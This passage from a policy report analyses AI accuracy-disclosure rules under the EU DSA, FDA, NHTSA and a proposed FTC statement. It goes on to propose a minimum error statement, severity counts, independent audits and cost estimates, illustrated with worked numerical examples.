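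The DSA also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, so researchers can check a company's summary against its individual records. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) did this for all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's intended structure. According to *Trading nuance for scale?*, X described all its decisions in the database as manual but acknowledged in its own reports that it used automated tools. Researchers can use this kind of check to find contradictions between a company's two accounts, but not to determine how many of its decisions were wrong.

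The Commission has since imposed a common template, and the first reports to use it were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Under the template, platforms report the precision and recall of their automated detection tools, which addresses much of Davy's criticism. To measure precision properly, a platform must have people check a sample of its removals, including those nobody appealed. To measure recall, it must also search for violations among the posts it left up.

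Platforms will still be hard to rank. Each one measures errors against its own rules, so a platform with vague or narrow rules can score well. Precision also falls as violations become rarer, as it does for any detector of rare failures. Suppose two platforms use the same software, which catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate posts:

| Share of posts that break the rules | Violations caught per 100,000 posts | Legitimate posts flagged | Precision |
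|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The second platform's software looks far worse, although it is identical and wrongly flags almost the same number of posts. Readers would also need the share of posts that break the rules, another figure Davy lists as missing.

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the law's most significant innovations, because critics have long regarded transparency reports as public relations. An auditor can check whether a platform calculated its figures as it described, but this check would not have helped much with TikTok's error rate, which may well have been correct by TikTok's own definition.

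### Medical devices and hospital software

In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market after their maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then publishes a summary of the evidence. These summaries follow no standard set of accuracy metrics, and many contain little that a hospital could use.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public documents for 130 AI devices. For 59 of them, the documents did not give the number of test cases. Among the other 71, the median was 300 cases. By the rule of three, a test of that size with no failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of 1 percent. The documents mentioned performance in demographic subgroups for only 17 of the 130 devices, and 126 were tested only retrospectively, on data collected before the evaluation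 began.

Three years later, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found similar gaps in a larger set of 692 devices. Detailed performance results appeared in 46.1 percent of the summaries. About 18 percent reported study participants' ages, and 3.6 percent reported their race or ethnicity.

Missing public information doesn't prove that a device is poorly tested, since the FDA's reviewers see confidential material that the summaries leave out, and some makers publish their results in journals. But a hospital choosing between two cleared devices often can't compare them on the public record, and it can't check for something like the chest-drain problem, where a model's overall score hid its weaker performance on untreated patients.

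From January 2025, a separate federal rule required developers of certified electronic health record software to let users see 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. These include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, and measures of its validity and fairness. This rule comes closest of any in the US to requiring results by slice, but it specifies only the kinds of result, not the metric. For some attributes, such as tests on outside data, a developer may state that the information is unavailable. The information goes to the software's users, not to the public, so outsiders cannot easily compare developers or find out how many attributes they left blank.

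In December 2025, less than a year after the rule took effect, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut in the rules for certified software.

### Crash reports

In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to report crashes rather than accuracy. The agency decides which crashes must be reported and publishes most of the data. Each report includes details such as the date, the worst injury and whether an airbag deployed, so the data show how severe each crash was. Researchers can also group the crashes themselves, for instance by city or type of road.

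The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drove, so crash rates can't be calculated from its data alone. Waymo's can be calculated only because the company also chooses to publish its mileage.

Comparisons between makers are less reliable for driver assistance, where a person is at the wheel and the maker may never learn of a crash. Suppose two makers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes. One maker receives data from its cars automatically and reports all 100, while the other relies on customer complaints and reports 20. The first maker then appears five times as dangerous. NHTSA warns users of the data about this difference. It is less of a problem for driverless fleets because operators constantly track their own vehicles.

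Changes to the reporting threshold can also look like changes in safety. In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed the duty to report minor crashes, partly by introducing a $1,000 threshold for property damage. A fall in total reports after that date is therefore weak evidence of safer driving. A fall in crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries would be stronger evidence.

### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

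In July 2026 the FTC, which had brought the case against Workado, proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The statement concerns companies that deliberately steer a model's answers toward aims they have not disclosed. It would not require any company to measure or publish an error rate.

President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025, and it appeared almost four months after the deadline, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the FTC's argument:

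1. AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect answers that no hidden aim has distorted.
3. A company that secretly trains a model toward another aim, such as correcting what it sees as historical injustices, defeats that expectation and may be deceiving its customers.
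4. Complying with a state law is no excuse, and federal law may override a state law that requires such deception.

The FTC's main example of such a state law is Colorado's AI Act, which it says could make developers liable when customers use their products in discriminatory ways. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said the law "appears to coerce" companies into changing their models' output.

The proposal treats steering differently from hallucination. Errors caused by the technology's limits would not in themselves be deceptive, but misstating how often they occur might be. A company could therefore break the law by secretly slanting its chatbot's answers to 0.1 percent of questions, even though a chatbot that got 10 percent of factual questions wrong would raise no concern if its maker described it honestly. Companies must already have competent and reliable evidence for advertised claims,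 so the part about misstated error rates adds little.

A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but only if the disclosure were prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. Changing expectations could be hard, given that general warnings had weak and mixed effects in the experiments.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws but opposes the proposal. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) distinguish a state forcing a viewpoint on a company from a company choosing one for its own product. They say the First Amendment protects that choice, as it protects the makers of video games. They argue that officials enforcing the policy would have to compare a company's stated values with its code and its model's answers,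 and so decide whether the model is ideologically honest. They also doubt that customers are deceived, since most chatbots already carry disclaimers and journalists publish tests of political bias.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects on similar grounds in a joint comment (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026). The three groups compare the proposal to a rule that newspapers with an undisclosed slant must change their editing or print a government-approved disclaimer. They warn that a later administration could use the same power against models' answers on climate or vaccines. They also argue that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. The EFF says the FTC has mischaracterized Colorado's law, which covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance.

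Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is only policing misleading commercial statements. That reply is convincing when a company advertises neutrality but secretly trains for something else. It is weaker when the supposed promise is only implied, because the FTC would then have to define a neutral answer.

In their joint comment, the three groups accept that accuracy makes sense for a medical classifier, whose answers can be checked against known diagnoses, but call the concept "incoherent" for a language model as a whole. They compare it to asking whether a search engine's algorithm is accurate. They are right that a general-purpose model's accuracy depends on what people ask it. But they also accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, which is enough to measure an error rate for a defined set of questions, as OpenAI has done with samples of its traffic.

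The comment period ended on July 31. The statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and there has been no report since that the FTC has adopted it.

### Comparable numbers and paperwork

The FTC's proposal produces no figures. The other five rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who receives the information | Metric | Slices | Severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers, regulators, partly the public | Provider chooses | Groups of people | Provider decides | None until December 2027 |
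| EU Digital Services Act | Public | Platforms chose until the 2026 template | EU languages, for the largest platforms | Not covered | Early error rates not comparable |
| FDA device summaries | Public | Varies by device | Seldom reported | No common scale | Often incomplete |
| Health-IT rule | Users of the software | Developer chooses | Fairness measures | No common scale | Proposed for removal |
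| NHTSA crash reports | Public | Crash types set by NHTSA | Readers can sort by place and road | Injury and airbag deployment | Comparable counts for driverless fleets, but no mileage |

Outsiders can compare companies with some confidence using only the crash reports, and only for driverless fleets whose mileage is known. The regulator defined the reportable events, and other people also record them, so a company that hid a crash would risk discovery. A platform that overstated its accuracy in the early DSA reports ran almost no such risk, because it had chosen its own definition of accuracy.

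The AI Act largely repeats the early DSA's design but also requires providers to justify their metrics. That justification may help an inspector, but a clinic comparing two melanoma apps could still find recall in one app's instructions and an F-score in the other's.

There is a case for leaving the metric open, since no single metric could suit both an MRI scanner and software that grades exams. A poorly chosen metric is also hard to remove from a statute, and Davy makes this complaint about the DSA's removal and appeal counts. However, the Commission issued the DSA's new template under a law already in force, so legislators do not have to choose between fixing a metric permanently and letting each company pick its own.

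## What regulators and auditors could reasonably require

Regulators can let companies choose a metric but specify what they must state about it. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed such rules, though mostly for readers who test models rather than those who buy finished products.

### Existing proposals

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) starts from the fact that a model can answer one question perfectly and fail on another that looks almost the same. It compares such a model to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 meters, where the long spans are weak. The average span is 5 meters, but long spans make up 80 percent of the bridge's length, so the average weighted by the distance people walk on each span is 6.8 meters (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). If users' questions are spread evenly over all possible tasks, many will likewise fall in the largest gaps in a model's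 knowledge, and a benchmark that tests each area once will understate the errors users meet.

Gans asks evaluators to publish four results:

1. the usual mean score
2. a measure of spread, such as the score on the worst topics
3. where possible, scores weighted by actual use in a few typical settings, such as consumer chat or coding
4. a separate result for tail risk, which stays out of the mean.

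Evaluators should also report how often a product answers at all.

Weighting errors by actual use can raise or lower the average error rate. In the invented query log, the worst topic receives only 1 percent of the queries, so weighting all topics equally overstates the error rate (9.5 percent instead of 1.37). Gans's formula for converting an equal-weight average into experienced error would raise the 9.5 percent to about 16, because it assumes that the worst areas are also the largest. Gans acknowledges that without this assumption the spread is only a warning sign, and prefers real usage weights.

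The model is also a reason not to rank products by one number. When large errors do disproportionately more harm than small ones, a buyer with a lot at stake can rationally choose a product with lower average accuracy but fewer extreme errors, while a buyer with little at stake would choose the product that is more accurate on average.

Other proposals concern how a score was produced. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents that list a model's intended uses and its separate results for different groups and conditions. Under the 2020 CONSORT-AI checklist, researchers running medical trials of AI systems should name the version they tested and report any analysis of its errors, or explain why they did none.

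Voluntary documentation has left large gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, the results came from only one party. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time. Some of the missing settings may be in the original reports but not in the databases the study used.

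The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to write guidance on such tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of this guidance, which is voluntary and covers only tests that a computer runs and scores. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 leading models urged NIST to recommend that evaluators also report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were.

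Regulators could require evaluators to run each task several times. Suppose two agents both succeed 70 percent of the time. One always fails on the same 30 percent of tasks, while the other has a 30 percent chance of failing on every attempt at any task. Over five runs, the first succeeds every time on 70 percent of tasks and the second on only about 17 percent (0.7⁵). A buyer can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails on, but can't do this with the second.

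NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, accuracy on the wider set needs a larger margin of error because it must account for which questions the benchmark includes. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider set. A company that publishes a margin of error should state which accuracy it applies to.

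The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) offers outside evaluators joint advice from nine countries and the EU. It recommends that evaluators who use a model as a grader check its grades against human judgments on a representative sample. The network also warns that automated grading tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. The advice does not cover hostile testing or how to interpret results.

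Proposals for independent audits go further because they would give outsiders access. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for standard reports of AI flaws and legal protection for the researchers who find them. Such protection would help auditors like Oumi, which had to disguise its software to test Google's AI Overviews. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal mainly covers safety and security practices, but an auditor with that much access could also check an accuracy figure.

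### A minimum statement

A company that publishes an accuracy figure could attach a statement of twelve items. To fill it in for the invented log, suppose that the assistant's maker drew 4,000 answers at random from each of the three topics and had people check all 12,000:

| Item | Entry for "98.63 percent accurate" |
|---|---|
| Source of inputs | Real queries, 4,000 per topic, weighted by each topic's share of traffic |
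| Unit of count | One answer |
| Denominator | 1,000,000 answers, of which people checked 12,000 |
| Exclusions | A further 250,000 queries, from business accounts or with attachments |
| Error rule | Any false statement that bears on the question |
| Grader and its error rate | Trained reviewers, with pharmacists for doses. A panel overturned 60 of their 1,200 "wrong" verdicts and found no missed errors in 3,000 answers marked right |
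| Abstentions | None |
| 95% interval | 98.42% to 98.84% |
| Version and date | Version 3.1 at default settings, June 2026 |
| Worst important slice | Medicine doses, 80% right (78.8% to 81.2%) |
| Errors by severity | About 8,100 minor, 5,010 major and 590 grave |
| Hostile inputs | Of 400 attacks, 12 succeeded at the first attempt and 40 within ten attempts |

The company would define the three severity classes beside the counts. Here, a minor error is unlikely to do harm, a major one could cost someone money or affect their health, and a grave one could cause serious injury. The checked answers contained these errors:

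| Topic | Minor | Major | Grave | Estimated grave errors in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Harder factual questions | 200 | 116 | 4 | 90 |
| Medicine doses | 0 | 600 | 200 | 500 |

The zero for routine requests is the least certain entry. By the rule of three, finding no grave errors in 4,000 answers is compatible with a rate as high as 75 per 100,000, or 675 grave errors in 900,000 routine requests, which would more than double the total. To learn more about grave errors, the company should next check more answers to routine requests, even though that is its most accurate topic.

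The figures must describe the product as people use it. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* gives an example from PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell blind children who is near them. The face recognition software had scored above 90 percent in earlier tests. But the system recognized only 10 percent of people when that software was combined with a second model and tested on realistic images, in which people often faced away.

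The PeopleLens team also watched users to decide how to weigh different errors. A child could often fix a missed face by looking up, but was confused when the glasses named someone who had already left. The team therefore concentrated on false identifications, especially repeated ones. A company that counts every error equally should at least explain which errors its users can notice and correct.

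Choosing the "worst important slice" needs a rule too, or a company could pick a harmless one. A regulator could list required slices for each field, such as doses, emergencies and pregnancy for a health assistant, and ask companies to add the worst slice they know of. Some slices will look worse than they are by chance. If a company tests 50 slices with 100 answers each, and the product is really 95 percent accurate on every slice, the lowest score will probably be about 90 percent. Retesting the lowest-scoring slices on new answers would correct for this.

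### Matching the duty to the stakes

Regulators could require any company that advertises an accuracy figure to publish the first nine of the twelve items and keep the supporting evidence on file. Requiring all twelve from the maker of a film recommendation app would be excessive. US companies must already have evidence for their advertised claims, so the new duty would be to show customers what the figure means.

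For consequential uses, regulators could also require companies to publish the results by slice, by severity and on hostile inputs. This requirement should apply whether or not a company advertises an accuracy figure. Otherwise, companies could avoid it by not advertising one, as Workado has done since its settlement.

A list of sectors won't identify all consequential uses. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites an Air Canada chatbot that falsely told a grieving passenger he could claim a discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The chatbot was making promises about money on the airline's behalf, even though customer service isn't a dangerous field. The amount of human checking also matters. The Princeton researchers note that 90 percent accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but too little for one that acts alone.

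Bajaj would go beyond disclosure and set acceptable failure rates for four classes of use, from experiments to critical decisions. A maximum failure rate makes sense where a regulator can define and count failures, such as weapons missed in a scanner test. General assistants have no agreed definition of failure, so disclosure would have to come first.

The largest products could face a third duty, to give an auditor access to their traffic. The EU's threshold of 45 million users for the largest platforms is one possible cutoff. The audit could work as follows:

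1. The auditor sets the sampling rule, including extra samples from dangerous topics, and the company removes identifying details from the conversations.
2. The auditor grades the answers inside the company's own systems and takes away only counts.
3. The auditor mixes in some answers with known errors to measure how many the graders miss.
4. For a new version, the company replays the same conversations, as in deployment simulation, and the auditor grades the new answers.

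The auditor has to draw its own sample, unlike Edgeworth, whose audits of ShotSpotter relied on errors that customers reported. It would also help if the regulator assigned the auditor, since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one.

### Gaming and trade secrets

Companies will optimize whatever number a regulator makes them publish. In the invented log, halving the errors on routine requests removes 2,250 wrong answers, while correcting every wrong dose removes 2,000. A company judged only on its average would gain more from improving the routine requests, and Gans makes the same point about benchmarks in general. Error counts by topic and severity show which errors a company chose to fix, though it can still train its product on known test questions.

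Secret tests reduce gaming. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program, announced in July 2026, in which NIST tests models on data that developers cannot see. But the program tests models, and a product's filters and instructions can change the result. The risk of gaming is a good reason not to make one public test or one weighted score the legal standard, but a weaker reason not to publish error counts from fresh samples of traffic. A company can improve those counts only by making fewer errors or by getting its graders to overlook them, and the auditor would detect the overlooking by planting errors.

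Trade secrets deserve protection in a few cases. Publishing successful attacks would help attackers, and publishing test questions would let developers train on them. The minimum statement requires neither. OpenAI and Waymo already publish many of the items it does require, without apparent damage to their businesses.

Each topic's share of traffic may be the most sensitive entry, because competitors could learn from it what customers use the product for. Companies could publish it in broad bands. Suppose the assistant's maker disclosed only that routine requests are 85 to 95 percent of traffic, harder questions 5 to 15 percent, and questions about doses at most 2 percent. An outside auditor who had measured the error rate for each category could then calculate that the overall rate is between 0.9 and 1.9 percent. Without the bands, the auditor could narrow it only to between 0.5 and 20 percent.

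### Privacy, cost and candor

Privacy is a stronger objection. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes, and a conversation can identify someone even after a company removes the names. This rules out publishing conversations and is a good reason not to let auditors keep copies. Even a count can reveal something if it concerns one user with a rare disease, so companies should merge very small groups in the public version.

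The sample should also exclude users who refuse to let anyone read their conversations. Excluding them weakens the results, but the company can publish how much traffic it excluded, and auditors can write and test similar questions themselves.

The cost depends mostly on how strong a claim the company makes. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and costs $50 an hour:

| Answers checked | What the check can support | Cost |
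|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Overall accuracy, within about 0.7 points | $1,700 |
| 12,000 | The statement above | $20,000 |
| 300,000, with no severe errors | "Fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000" | $500,000 |

Experts would cost more, but a small firm could afford the first row and could avoid the third by not making the claim. The objection is stronger for consequential uses, where slices and severity counts are compulsory. A small firm can't copy its supplier's figures, because they may not hold for its own product, as Workado's case and PeopleLens show. Regulators could accept smaller samples with wider margins of error, or pay for shared sets of test cases. They shouldn't exempt small firms altogether, because a wrong dose from a small firm's product is just as dangerous.

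Liability may discourage honest reporting more than cost does. A company that publishes an estimate of 590 grave errors gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it, while a competitor that never measured its errors has no estimate to disclose. Making measurement compulsory removes much of the competitor's advantage. Legislators could also provide that a published error rate does not by itself prove that a product is defective.

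Aviation is a partial precedent. The Princeton researchers credit the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects anonymous incident reports, with enormous gains in safety. But a company's public error count is not anonymous, and any legal protection for disclosing errors should not cover the harm they cause. A patient injured by a wrong dose should still be able to sue, and a company that knew about the problem and did nothing should be in a worse position than one that tried to fix it.

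Lawsuits and complaints cannot replace measurement. Bajaj classed 53 percent of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent, meaning the operator's monitoring showed nothing wrong. The sample is small and includes only failures that somebody discovered, so the true share may well be higher.

### Rare events and unread statements

A severity table can give a false impression of precision. The estimate of 90 grave errors on harder questions comes from four cases, and the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 230. So instead of a single figure for a rare failure, companies should report the number of answers they checked, the number of failures they found and the upper limit that follows. Under such a rule, a company could report "no grave errors in 4,000 answers, so at most 75 per 100,000", but not a bare rate such as Pieces Technologies' "less than 1 per 100,000".

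The last objection is that hardly anyone will read twelve items, which is probably true of consumers. Reuel and colleagues note that even professionals have been slow to adopt documentation that requires filling in long forms. But hospitals, journalists and competitors need only a few careful readers each, and Reuel and colleagues' tool shows how software can collect such records and present them differently to researchers and policymakers.

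Consumers could see two sentences wherever the accuracy figure appears: "In June 2026, 98.6 percent of answers were right. For medicine doses, 80 percent were right." Cabrera and colleagues' experiment with descriptions of an AI's weak spots is some evidence that the second sentence would help. A regulator could test several wordings on a few hundred people before making one compulsory. Even a good label would not replace fixing the dosing errors or having the assistant decline to give doses.

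### What cannot be required yet

Companies could produce most of the statement with existing methods. They already know their product's version, the period they sampled and what they left out. Statisticians have long known how to calculate the intervals, and evaluators can check a grader by having people regrade some of its work. Severity counts are feasible now in fields where professionals can agree on what a dangerous error is, such as dosing.

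Continuous monitoring is less mature. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that tested methods and even common terms were only beginning to emerge. Experts had not agreed on how often to monitor a product or how much of the monitoring to automate. A law that required only "adequate monitoring" would therefore let each company decide what was adequate, much as the early EU rules on content moderation let platforms define accuracy.

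Several other measurements also lack a dependable method:

- **A common severity scale for general-purpose assistants.** NIST has tried combining many indicators in a pilot program, but in its report on the pilot, NIST says it still intends to explore how to weight them.
- **The worst slice that nobody has labeled.** Software can find some hidden groups of errors, but it missed others in the X-ray studies.
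- **Rates of failures too rare to count.** Forecasts from small tests have been wrong by a factor of about 50 on average.
- **Harm that builds up over weeks, or that agents cause on live systems.** Current simulations mostly cover single answers or imitated tools.

When there is no proven way to measure how often a type of failure occurs, a regulator can require companies to describe what they looked for, how they searched and what they found, without requiring a failure rate. If the detailed reporting items are in a template that an agency can revise, as they now are under the Digital Services Act, the agency can add a rate once a measurement method has worked on several companies' products.
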